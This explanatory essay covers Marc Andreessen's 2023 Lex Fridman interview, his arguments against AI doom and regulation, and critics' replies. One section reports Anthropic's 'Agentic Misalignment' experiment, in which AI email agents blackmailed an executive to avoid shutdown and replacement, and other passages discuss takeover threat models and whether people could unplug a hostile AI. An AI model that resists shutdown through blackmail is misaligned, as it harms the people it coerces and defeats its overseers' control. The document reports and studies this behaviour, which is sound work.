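# Marc Andreessen on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023: his case against AI doom and AI regulation

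## What was the interview, and what was it answering?

Marc Andreessen is an American software engineer and investor. As a student at the University of Illinois, he co-created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser. He then co-founded Netscape, which brought web browsing to the general public, and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In June 2023 he gave a three-hour interview to Lex Fridman, an AI researcher with a popular podcast, and spent well over an hour of it defending "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay he had published two weeks before. He argued mainly against AI doom, the view that advanced AI may well kill or permanently disempower humanity. He said that this fear had no scientific content, and that the regulation it inspired would do great damage and shield the biggest AI companies from competition.

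Andreessen had a financial stake in the question. Guzman (2023) reported on the essay for Fortune the day it came out, in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world,'*, and noted that AI was core to many of the startups he invests in. According to Analytics India Magazine, his firm, a16z, had raised $32.4 billion across 27 funds, and it hired the founder Anjney Midha to lead its AI investing. By January 2024, a page on a16z's website included a section for its "AI portfolio".

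### The episode

The conversation is episode 386 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, titled "Future of the Internet, Technology, and AI". Fridman released it on 21 June 2023. His other guests that summer included Mark Zuckerberg, the Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales, Benjamin Netanyahu and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had signed one of the warnings that Andreessen was answering. The audio version lasts 3 hours 15 minutes. The YouTube version is about four minutes shorter and has more than a million views, on a channel with about 4.8 million subscribers.

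Fridman starts with Google Search, the training of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), truth, journalism and AI startups. He then takes Andreessen through the future and history of browsers, Steve Jobs, software engineering, JavaScript and Netscape. The last half hour goes to the evolution of technology, how to learn, advice for young people, happiness and the meaning of life. The argument about AI sits between these, in six chapters:

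| Chapter | Start (audio version) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Why AI will save the world | 1:30:22 | 8 min |
| Dangers of AI | 1:38:20 | 30 min |
| Nuclear energy | 2:08:40 | 12 min |
| Misinformation | 2:20:37 | 15 min |
| AI and the economy | 2:35:57 | 6 min |
| China | 2:42:05 | 4 min |

That makes about 76 minutes, close to two-fifths of the recording. "Dangers of AI" is the longest chapter, nearly four times as long as the one on AI's benefits.

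### What had happened that spring

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, in mid-March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

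The signatories worried about more than extinction. They asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda, whether all the jobs should be automated away, and whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The letter already contained three of the five fears that Andreessen would list in June. The signatories also said they were not calling for a halt to AI development in general. For someone worried about regulation, though, the six-month pause probably mattered less than the letter's calls for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, and liability for harm caused by AI.

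Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for about two decades, thought the letter asked for far too little. His article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), which TIME ran on 29 March and which Andreessen relies on, called for a shutdown. Yudkowsky wanted governments to close all the large clusters of GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. He also wanted a cap on the computing power anyone could use for training, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would track every GPU sold, and international agreements would stop the work from moving abroad.

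Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* quotes Yudkowsky on enforcing the moratorium by attacking data centres. If intelligence services found that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, he wrote, other states should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was needed to reduce the risk from large training runs.

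Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes, carried out by states to enforce an international ban, and accepted a risk of nuclear war. He did not propose nuclear strikes on data centres, and he later said on Twitter that he had never meant the first use of nuclear weapons. Andreessen blurs this distinction in his essay, where he lists "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war" among the restrictions that AI's critics want and later writes of "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI". He also treats the call for force as typical of people who fear AI, although the pause letter, which thousands signed, did not call for force.

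Then, on 16 May, Sam Altman, chief executive of the leading AI company, OpenAI, urged Congress to regulate AI in testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed that the government license AI systems above a certain level of capability. As Guzman noted, Altman also said he opposed regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the firms it regulates. Andreessen still thought capture was the likely result.

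Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, who had left Google that month to speak about the dangers. After that, it was hard to attribute the fear to people who did not understand the technology. Andreessen spends part of his essay on why people who build AI would call it deadly.

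### The essay of 6 June

a16z published the essay a week after the extinction statement. It is nearly 7,000 words long, and its positive case comes first. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, starts from the research on human intelligence. Smarter people, he writes, do better in almost every part of life, from school and work to health, parenting and the handling of conflict. Intelligence also produced science, medicine, art and law, and with them a rise in living standards that he puts at 10,000-fold over 4,000 years, without giving a source. AI can now add machine intelligence to the human kind. Everything that intelligence improves should therefore improve further, and AI becomes "a way to make everything we care about better".

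He predicts from this that every child will have an infinitely patient AI tutor, and every adult an assistant that is part coach and part therapist. He expects scientists, artists and doctors to work with AI partners, and leaders to make better decisions. He thinks better leadership decisions may matter most, because their effects spread to everyone being led. He also expects faster growth, a golden age in the arts and fewer deaths in war, since commanders with AI advisers will make fewer terrible mistakes.

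The research Andreessen appeals to compares people with one another, so it doesn't show whether a person with a clever assistant gets what a cleverer person gets. On that question, he links to little more than news stories: one about an AI art generator, one about therapy by chatbot and one about a comparison in which chatbots showed more empathy than doctors. Some of the outcomes on his list, such as occupational status, also depend partly on rank and cannot rise for everybody at once. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated a copy of the essay, objected that Andreessen counts the achievements of human intelligence and leaves out the weapons. Andreessen does discuss harmful uses later, but he doesn't weigh them against those achievements.

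The rest of the essay deals with what he calls a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the danger. He takes up five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with hate speech and misinformation, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He rejects all but the last. He thinks existing law, together with AI built for defence, is mostly enough to deal with criminals and terrorists who use AI.

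On jobs, Andreessen answers that the amount of work isn't fixed. He says machines lower prices, people spend what they save on other things, and making those things creates new jobs at higher wages. He thinks this would hold even if AI replaced all existing human labour, because prices would fall to almost nothing and new demand would grow enormously. On inequality, he argues that the owners of a technology get richest by selling it to everyone, and he blames today's inequality on housing, education and health care, where he thinks government keeps new technology out.

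He then adds a danger of his own, which he calls the greatest, that China will come to dominate AI instead of the United States and its allies. His closing proposals follow from that danger. Big AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can, but governments should not protect them from competitors. Startups should have the same freedom to build, and governments should neither obstruct nor aid them. Open source AI, meaning models whose workings anyone can download and change, should face no regulatory barriers. Governments should work with companies to use AI against each area of risk, and should put the full power of the state, science and private industry behind beating China.

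This programme is less libertarian than its tone suggests. Two of the five proposals call for vigorous government action, and he wants the state to show restraint mainly towards developers. The plan also suits a firm whose business is funding startups.

### Why he wrote it, and who welcomed it

Fridman's show was one of several places where Andreessen made his case. He had already discussed the essay with Martin Casado, a partner at his firm, in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), and the online magazine The Free Press published his argument as *AI Will Save the World*. He gave the fullest account of his motives in *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, with Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. They recorded it at about the time Fridman's episode came out, and Thompson published it on 29 June.

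Andreessen gave Thompson two reasons. First, he thought people in technology have a general duty to explain what they are building, especially when the field moves so fast that it surprises even him. Second, he was frustrated, much as he had been in April 2020, when New York hospitals ran short of protective gowns and the city asked for rain ponchos. That earlier frustration had led him to write the essay "It's Time to Build". He said he could have lived with other people's hysteria about AI, but "the hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", and in Brussels and other capitals, and he felt he had to answer the demands for new laws. Shin (2023) used that remark as the headline of her Fortune report, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*.

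He also objected to treating warnings from AI's inventors as authoritative. He told Thompson that expertise in building a technology does not make anyone good at predicting its effects on society, and he pointed to the nuclear physicists who had campaigned against nuclear power. He recommended a book on the subject, *When Reason Goes on Holiday*, which Fridman also lists among the books for his episode. Thompson asked whether the same objection applied to Andreessen himself, as the co-founder of Netscape. Andreessen replied that he was only one voice among many and was not the one forecasting doom. He counted himself among people who distrust sweeping visions of any kind and prefer to go a step at a time. Thompson pointed out that he showed no such restraint about the benefits. Andreessen said that he expected those to come gradually too, which is hard to reconcile with an essay in which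 he looks forward to "a material utopia" and the curing of all diseases.

Thompson and Andreessen touched only lightly on money. Thompson said at the start that he usually avoids interviewing venture capitalists because they tend to "talk their book", or promote what they have invested in. Andreessen joked that Thompson's other guests were no purer, and said that as a regulated investor he tries not to mention specific companies. But his firm had a stake in how governments would treat the whole industry, and not naming companies doesn't remove that stake. In the essay he had told readers to discount what AI safety researchers say because they are "paid to be doomers". Jacobs made the same point about Andreessen, saying that he gets paid more the more AI succeeds. Neither remark shows that anyone's argument is wrong, but a reader who discounts one side's claims because of money has to do the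 same for the other.

The early welcome came from people who already shared much of Andreessen's outlook. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the essay in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* and called it "self-recommending", without arguing for or against it. He quoted the passage in which Andreessen grants that AI will help criminals and hostile governments. Thompson told his readers that he generally agreed with Andreessen about AI, and that his attempts to press him might not satisfy everyone. He asked what evidence would change Andreessen's mind, and whether a machine far more intelligent than people might treat them as people treat chimpanzees. But when the talk turned to nuclear power, he made Andreessen's case himself and apologised for "being a bad challenger of you because I mostly agree".

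## Why did Andreessen say AI would not kill everyone, and do his reasons hold?

Andreessen compared people who fear extinction from AI to members of apocalyptic cults. He said that nobody could test their prediction, that machines don't want anything, and that a hostile AI would struggle to get the hardware it needed. His demand for a testable prediction is his best argument, and it has partly held up. The other two give little reason to think that a very capable AI would be safe.

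### Panics and cults

In the essay, Andreessen traces the fear of our own creations from Prometheus through *Frankenstein* to the *Terminator* films. He then says that concern about AI has become a cult, one of a long line of Western millenarian movements, which expect the present world to end soon and organise themselves around that belief. He made the same comparison on the podcast. Some of these movements turned violent, and he took Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes as a sign that this one could too.

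Fridman answered that a person can rate the risk high and ask only for a pause. The thousands who signed the pause letter had done this. His answer addresses the charge that these people are dangerous, but it doesn't show that they are right about the risk.

People who believe AI will kill everyone could be right no matter how they came to believe it, just as a hypochondriac can have cancer. The history of failed doomsday predictions justifies, at most, giving a new one low odds until someone gives reasons for it. That seems fair, though the record is less reassuring than it looks, because anyone alive to check it would find only failures, whatever the true risk was. Once someone gives reasons, a critic has to deal with them.

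Andreessen took his distrust of warnings from AI's inventors further on Fridman's show. In *John von Neumann wanted to start World War III* (2023), a clip from the episode, he calls scientists' record of moral judgement about their own technology "terrible, catastrophically bad". He says they have spent their lives in laboratories and know little history, theology or ethics. The mathematician John von Neumann was so sure of a third world war that he urged the United States to strike the Soviet Union before the Soviets had the bomb. Andreessen thinks the people who passed the bomb's secrets to Moscow kept the Iron Curtain up 50 years longer than necessary.

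Von Neumann is a good example for Andreessen because he was brilliant, was certain of catastrophe, recommended mass killing to prevent it, and turned out to be wrong. The spies are a weaker example, because Andreessen also credits nuclear weapons with preventing a third world war through mutual assured destruction, which requires both sides to have them. Fridman pointed out that the spies had argued along those lines. These scientists were wrong about politics but right about what the bomb could do, and whether engineers can control a very capable AI is at least partly a technical question too.

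Other people in technology noticed how much of Andreessen's essay was about the critics' characters. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, from the venture capital firm Point Nine, agrees completely with his list of benefits. Point Nine was itself investing in AI startups, so the complaint can't be put down to dislike of technology or a salary in AI safety. The article explains the worry with the standard example of an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. Its author would "genuinely LOVE to hear" a compelling answer from Andreessen, but found psychoanalysis of the people who worry and one sentence on the substance, in which Andreessen says that AI has no goals because it isn't alive. The author thinks that sentence packs in a remarkable number of questionable assumptions.

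This criticism is a little unfair, because Andreessen also asks for a testable hypothesis. The author also doesn't say which assumptions are wrong. But the complaint about proportion is right.

Dwarkesh Patel, who had hosted Andreessen on his podcast, raised a similar objection in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023). He shared many of Andreessen's views, including that people exaggerate the harm from misinformation and inequality, that careless regulation could do more harm than good, and that it would be bad for China to pull ahead. But he disagreed about whether people can control AI systems at least as capable as themselves, and thought Andreessen had offered slogans and accusations on that question. One reader of the essay rightly pointed out that proving every believer in AI doom belongs to a cult would not settle whether AI will kill us. Another reader remarked that Andreessen had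 been quick to block Patel.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wondered why someone as intelligent as Andreessen would argue this way. In *The Dial of Progress* (2023), he suggested that Andreessen and Tyler Cowen think society has a single dial for progress. On this view, the public cannot hold one attitude to AI and another to housing, medicine or nuclear power, so any restriction, even a sensible one, turns the dial down for everything. Mowshowitz agreed that society obstructs far too much in most fields, but he thought AI was the exception because progress elsewhere could not make up for extinction.

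The theory fits Andreessen's habit of answering questions about AI with stories about nuclear power, which he was still doing in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025). But it is a guess about motives, and it doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

### The demand for a test

In the essay, Andreessen asks for a testable hypothesis, something that would falsify it, and a way to know when AI is entering a danger zone. When he repeated this on the podcast, Fridman tried to suggest what could disprove the fear that AI will kill everyone.

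Part of the demand is fair. The extinction statement of May 2023 is a single sentence. The pause letter set its threshold at GPT-4, but its signatories did not show that the danger started there. Anyone who wants governments to close data centres should be able to say what findings would justify reopening them.

An untested danger may still be large. Nobody can run a trial of nuclear war between the great powers either, but people estimate its chance from things they can study, such as false alarms and how leaders behaved in past crises. For AI, researchers can study whether training produces goals that the developers did not intend, whether models behave differently when they detect a test, and how long models can work without help. Evidence on each should raise or lower a reasonable person's estimate of the danger.

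Andreessen also doesn't apply his standard to his own claims. He predicts that AI will never develop motives of its own, but names no result that would change his mind. His account of the Iron Curtain depends on a history that never happened, and he admits in the clip that such claims are counterfactuals.

The founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work, made a more careful form of the argument in November 2025. Their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares think that companies using anything like today's training methods will produce AI systems with alien preferences, and that these systems, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they prefer. They rely heavily on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection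 shaped people to pass on their genes, they argue, but nobody could have predicted from this that people would love ice cream.

The Mechanize founders answered that if a theory is about existing training methods, existing models should provide evidence for it. The book, they said, offers parables and a long story about a fictional AI instead of such evidence. They also complained that its theory fits any result, since bad behaviour by a model would confirm it and good behaviour is what a scheming AI would show too. This argument is much better than Andreessen's because the founders address a specific theory and say where evidence should appear. They also have a commercial interest in AI, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

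Yudkowsky and Soares discount good behaviour because every test has to take place before an AI could overpower humanity, and a method that works then may fail afterwards, when nobody would get a second try. This reasoning is coherent, and some engineering failures do follow this pattern. But if no amount of good behaviour beforehand could lower their estimate of the risk, they are asking everyone else to rely on theory alone, and theory hardly justifies near-certainty about a technology this new. A more moderate view is that good behaviour in today's models is some evidence about future models, but counts for less as the gap in ability between them grows.

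So the argument is quite strong against someone who is sure of doom, but much weaker against someone who puts the risk at one in ten, which would still justify alarm.

### "Not alive"

Andreessen writes in the essay that AI "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive", and that it will not come alive any more than a toaster will. He argues that animals have drives because their ancestors competed to survive for billions of years, while AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He therefore considers it a category error, which means attributing to a thing a property that its kind cannot have, to expect motives from AI.

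The critics' argument requires AI to have goals only in the sense that it steers towards some outcome and finds ways around obstacles. A chess program has goals in this sense. It feels nothing about winning, yet it sacrifices pieces, sets traps and blocks its opponent's plans. If having a goal requires feelings, Andreessen may be right that AI has none, but that makes no difference to anyone's safety.

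They usually add the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant system could have making paperclips as its only goal. Bostrom also argues that an AI would be better able to achieve almost any goal if it had more resources and nobody turned it off. If the thesis is right, high intelligence wouldn't by itself keep a machine from having a bad goal, but the critics would still have to show that training tends to produce such goals.

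Patel replied on the question of control, writing that the engineers who built Chernobyl did not want a meltdown and the biologists in Wuhan did not want to release a pandemic. The second example assumes that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, which remains in dispute, but Chernobyl is enough to support his point. People who build and own a machine know what they intend it to do, but their intentions are little guide to what it will do. Patel also used Andreessen's fear of China to support his own case, arguing that much of the harm from China developing advanced AI first would come from its neglect of the control problem. One of his readers disagreed and thought the Chinese government had more reason than anyone to solve that problem, because it insists on obedience.

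Another reader went further and argued that developers train language models towards the goal of predicting text accurately, and that other goals may emerge from it. But training can reward a model for something without producing a model that pursues it, just as evolution favoured the spread of genes and produced people who use contraception. This doesn't support Andreessen's case, because it means that developers may not know what they have made.

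A week after Fridman's episode, Andreessen defended the argument at length in a debate with the philosopher and neuroscientist Sam Harris. *Debating the Future of AI* (Harris, 2023) covered alignment, evolution and the current state of language models. According to Summify's *Debating the Future of AI*, a machine-made summary, Andreessen repeated that AI has no survival instinct and called the fear a superstition. Harris replied that general intelligence brings autonomy, and that autonomy leads to goals nobody foresaw. He compared AI to people who kill insects while putting up a building, without any ill will. Andreessen's point about evolution is a decent answer to the idea that AI would hate us, but it doesn't address Harris's example, in which the harm doesn't depend on hatred.

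### AGI, chips and good manners

Andreessen told Fridman that people who fear AI use a sleight of hand when they switch from "AI" to "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Engineers can examine existing AI, but AGI was hypothetical in 2023. He made a similar complaint to Harris about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he thought defined intelligence vaguely and conflated different types of AI.

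The definitions of AGI were loose, and they still are. But OpenAI had announced AGI as its aim years before, so the worriers weren't using the idea as a trick, and it was reasonable to ask what would happen if a company succeeded. Andreessen's own case also relied on something like AGI. When he described the benefits to Fridman, he talked about AI reaching Einstein's level and going beyond it. Patel's readers disagreed about this. One said Andreessen had promised only to augment human intelligence, and another said everything he expected AI to do implied more than that. If he expects cures from AI that surpasses Einstein, he can't easily rule out such AI when he considers the dangers.

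As a practical objection, Andreessen asked where an evil AGI would get its GPUs. Chips were scarce in 2023, and running a large model takes a great deal of power. He also told Harris that people could unplug a hostile AI or disable it with an electromagnetic pulse, which he called the thermodynamic objection. Harris answered that people would by then depend on AI for health care and finance, so shutting it off might bring those down too.

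Harris has the better case, at least for the long run. A misaligned system would not need to acquire chips, because its makers would already have installed it on them. The objection has some force in the short run, because an AI that had to hide from its owners would struggle to obtain much computing power unnoticed.

Andreessen also found chatbots reassuring because they can already discuss moral questions with some subtlety. He described them to Harris as a mirror of what humanity has written. Harris brought up the chatbot that had urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. One conversation is weak evidence, but it suggests that a chatbot can reason well about right and wrong and still act badly, a gap that researchers could measure by 2025.

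### Later evidence

Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* in June 2025. They tested 16 models from several companies as email agents at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the model has instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It reads company emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon and replace it with a system that has a different goal. The researchers never suggested blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

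When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the goal conflict, nearly all the models did not blackmail the executive. That suggests the situation drove the behaviour, rather than a general tendency to blackmail. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it. In some of their written reasoning, the models acknowledged that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway, which makes their ability to converse about morality less reassuring.

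The obvious objection is that the experiment was contrived, and the researchers largely agree. They had ruled out the milder options and placed the compromising emails where the model was almost certain to see them, and they knew of no such case in real use. A model trained on fiction may recognise the set-up of a thriller and write the next scene. Andreessen's side made this argument in 2026. summaries.pages.dev's *Joe Rogan Experience #2501*, an error-prone machine summary of his appearance on Joe Rogan's show, includes a comparison of language models to scriptwriters who will write whatever a user asks for. It also records a complaint that researchers at Berkeley, in a different study of self-preservation, had primed their model with a fictional company name from its training data.

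The Anthropic team partly answered this objection in one version of the experiment, where they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. A model that was only playing along with an obvious fiction would probably show the opposite pattern, although a model's statements about what it believes are weak evidence. Also, a model with access to email can send the same blackmail email whether or not it is role-playing.

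The study is evidence against Andreessen's flat statement that AI has no goals, because these systems pursued an assigned aim by means nobody had asked for, even though they were not alive. It does not show that AI will kill anyone outside a simulation.

Andreessen's question about the danger zone now has a partial answer. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. That length was about one hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put it at up to 27 hours for public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It also found that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year, on mostly software tasks. This is the kind of yardstick Andreessen said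 did not exist, but it doesn't measure what models would try to do, so a high score doesn't show that a system is dangerous.

METR assessed the danger more directly in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, which supports Andreessen against anyone who thought the models of 2026 were already likely to cause a catastrophe. But METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. It also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's assessment did not rely on Andreessen's argument that AI is mere code. If METR is right about why the risk is low, that reason gets weaker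 as the models improve, and by METR's other measurements they are improving fast.

### What he says about AGI now

In 2023, Andreessen treated talk of AGI as a way of changing the subject, but in May 2026 he told Rogan that AGI had arrived. TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months ago* (2026) reports that he described AGI as AI on a par with humans and called models such as GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 "as smart as a person". ForkLog's *Bots Manage Bots* points out that he offered this as a personal assessment and cited no scientific definition. He was now using the term as loosely as the people he had criticized for leaving it vague.

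Andreessen could fairly say that events so far support him, since he says AGI is here and everyone is still alive. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom worry mainly about systems far more capable than people, so surviving AI roughly as capable as people is a weak test of what they predicted.

His view of autonomy has held up less well. In 2023 he told the podcast host Jordan Harbinger why he thought AGI would not become autonomous. The summary of his conversation with Rogan describes coding agents that work around the clock with brief human check-ins, and includes a forecast that bots will outnumber people by orders of magnitude within 20 years. He can still distinguish carrying out a task alone from choosing one's own aims, and according to the summary he holds that language models have no innate drives. But the models in Anthropic's experiment resorted to blackmail while carrying out a task alone.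 It is also harder to believe that people could simply unplug AI if bots far outnumber them and much of the economy runs on bots.

Andreessen has since made a better argument, about speed. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), recorded for the Latent Space podcast, he says that utopians and doomers are both too optimistic about the pace of change, because the world is eight billion people and their messy affairs. That is plausible for hospitals, schools and law firms, where people and institutions have to change before the technology can do much. It is less plausible for an AI that acts against its owners' wishes, because it would not have to wait for anyone to adopt it.

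## Why did he oppose regulating AI, and what did critics answer?

Andreessen's main objection to AI regulation was that the biggest AI companies would shape the rules and use them to shut out competitors. He writes in the essay that such companies use sincere reformers, whom he calls Baptists, as cover "even when the Baptists are right", so people who take the risk of extinction seriously still have to answer him. The best answers are about how to write the rules, and they accept much of his objection. His arguments from the history of the atomic bomb and from China are weaker, and in places they support his critics.

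### Baptists and bootleggers

The label comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), in which the economist Bruce Yandle considered laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained from them too, because for one day a week they had no legal competition. Yandle thought rules are most likely to succeed politically when they have both kinds of supporter. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for a rule, and the bootleggers have a financial reason to keep working for it.

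Yandle was explaining which rules succeed, and a rule with both kinds of supporter may still be a good one. His theory is more useful for spotting bad details in a rule than for judging the whole rule. For example, the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act pushed new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted to keep their customers. A simple limit on emissions could have cleaned the air for less money.

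Andreessen moves the story to national Prohibition in the 1920s, when devout Christians wanted to save the country's morals and criminals made fortunes from illegal sales. He expanded on it in a conversation with Vijay Pande, a partner at his firm, and Fortune (2023) reported the conversation in July. In his version for AI, the Baptists are the people who believe AI threatens human existence, and he grants that they would pass a polygraph. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from competition by startups and open source.

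He also suspects that some of the apparent Baptists are bootleggers, because their universities, think tanks or campaign groups pay them to attack AI. Jacobs, the literary scholar who annotated the essay, followed one of the links given for this charge to a Stanford project whose researchers had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern. The charge also doesn't fit the theory well, since a university researcher gains nothing from a cartel of AI companies.

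Andreessen says little about how licensing would lead to such a cartel, but it could happen without anyone being dishonest. A government that licenses AI systems has to decide which ones are dangerous and what tests they must pass. Many of the people who know enough to advise it work for the leading companies, and they will tend to recommend tests that their own models can pass. Much of the cost of testing, security and legal work is the same for a company of ten people as for OpenAI, and a developer that publishes its model can't guarantee how other people will use it. So fewer competitors enter the market, and the companies that hold licences have the money and the motive to lobby for stricter rules.

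His own example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He says that reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks took over the law and are now much larger. That isn't enough to show regulatory capture, because several of the banks had grown by buying failing rivals in 2008, before the law, and Congress put its heaviest requirements on the largest ones. Small banks, which complained about the fixed costs of compliance, would have been a better example. AI startups could well have the same complaint.

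In the essay's closing proposals, he argues instead for letting everyone compete, with no company protected from rivals. He thinks even startups that fail would push large companies to do better. Anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters of open-weight models. He values these models even when they lose to commercial products, because students can learn from them and people without much money can use them.

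Competition gives companies a good reason to please their customers, but much less reason to protect people who never bought anything. That hardly matters if AI is as harmless as Andreessen thinks, but if it isn't, competition could make things worse by putting any company that spends longer on testing at a disadvantage. The risk of regulatory capture is a reason to write rules carefully, however dangerous AI is. It justifies having no rules for developers only if Andreessen is also right that AI isn't very dangerous.

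Self-interest also doesn't show whether a regulation is good. Seat belt makers profited when governments required seat belts, which save lives. A campaign against regulation can also have Baptists, such as programmers who believe on principle that software should be free, and bootleggers, such as investors whose startups would rather not pay for tests. Andreessen ends the essay by saying that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can. In 2023 he was also a director of Meta, which released its Llama 2 model for others to download that July. He seems to believe his argument and stands to gain from it, so he could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger under his own scheme.

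### Licences and lawsuits

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues proposed safety standards for the most capable models, a requirement that developers register and report what they were building, and enforcement powers that might include licences. They acknowledged that such a system could reduce competition and that companies might capture it. Partly for that reason, they wanted it to cover only a small number of frontier models.

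This limit removes much of the worry about startups, at least at first. Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and a company that can afford to train something better can afford tests and lawyers. But computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold would apply to smaller companies every year unless regulators kept raising it. Andreessen could also fairly point out that the paper had co-authors at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

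In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a system that doesn't require anyone to approve AI before its release. He argued that developers should pay for the harm their systems cause even if they took reasonable care. Nobody can collect damages after an extinction, and a bankrupt startup can't pay for a lesser disaster. Weil would therefore let courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been far worse, and he would require developers to carry insurance. A company that shares Andreessen's view of the danger should expect to pay little under this system. Large AI companies would also find the system harder to capture, because courts decide each case separately, after the harm has occurred. But judges and juries would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that didn't happen, and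 they may do it badly.

Some sceptics of AI doom agreed with Andreessen about licensing, but for different reasons. In June 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who often criticise AI hype, published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They expected training costs to fall until nobody could enforce a licence, and thought that relying on a few companies' models would create new risks, since a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it. They preferred to strengthen society's defences against misuse.

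Patel was also wary of careless regulation, so almost everyone in this argument expects some AI rules to be bad. Unlike most of them, Andreessen concludes that developers should face no new rules.

### Speech, crime and open models

Andreessen also feared for free speech. In the essay, he accepted that every platform needs some limits, since every country bans some content and nearly everyone wants to keep out child pornography and incitement to violence. But he thought that once there is a system for removing the worst material, officials and activists will demand that it cover more and more. He called this slippery slope "an inevitability" and said he had watched it happen to social media. He expected AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so he thought a "thought police" with power over AI output would matter far more than one with power over Twitter.

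He told Jordan Harbinger that people who want controls on speech had "hijacked" an older movement that feared killer machines. He said the movement's name changed from "AI safety" to "AI alignment", and that its purpose changed after the 2016 election, when many people decided that social media had tricked voters. There was friction between the two groups, but his history of the words is wrong, because Yudkowsky's own institute used "alignment" for the problem of getting a very capable AI to act in people's interests.

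Jacobs agreed with Andreessen that absolute free speech is not an option, but objected that most people who worry about AI are not the ones who want speech codes, Yudkowsky being an obvious example. He also cited the old maxim that the abuse of a thing is no argument against its proper use, without which "we could have no laws at all". Both objections are sound. A regulator could test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon without having any power over its answers about politics. Andreessen's experience with social media is a good reason to write that limit into the law.

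Companies also restrict what their chatbots say when no regulator requires it, and Andreessen's plan would let them continue. His remedies are competition and open models. According to a machine summary of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode, he also preferred filters on the user's device to filters on a company's servers. He praised Community Notes, Twitter's system for showing a correction only if people who usually disagree find it helpful.

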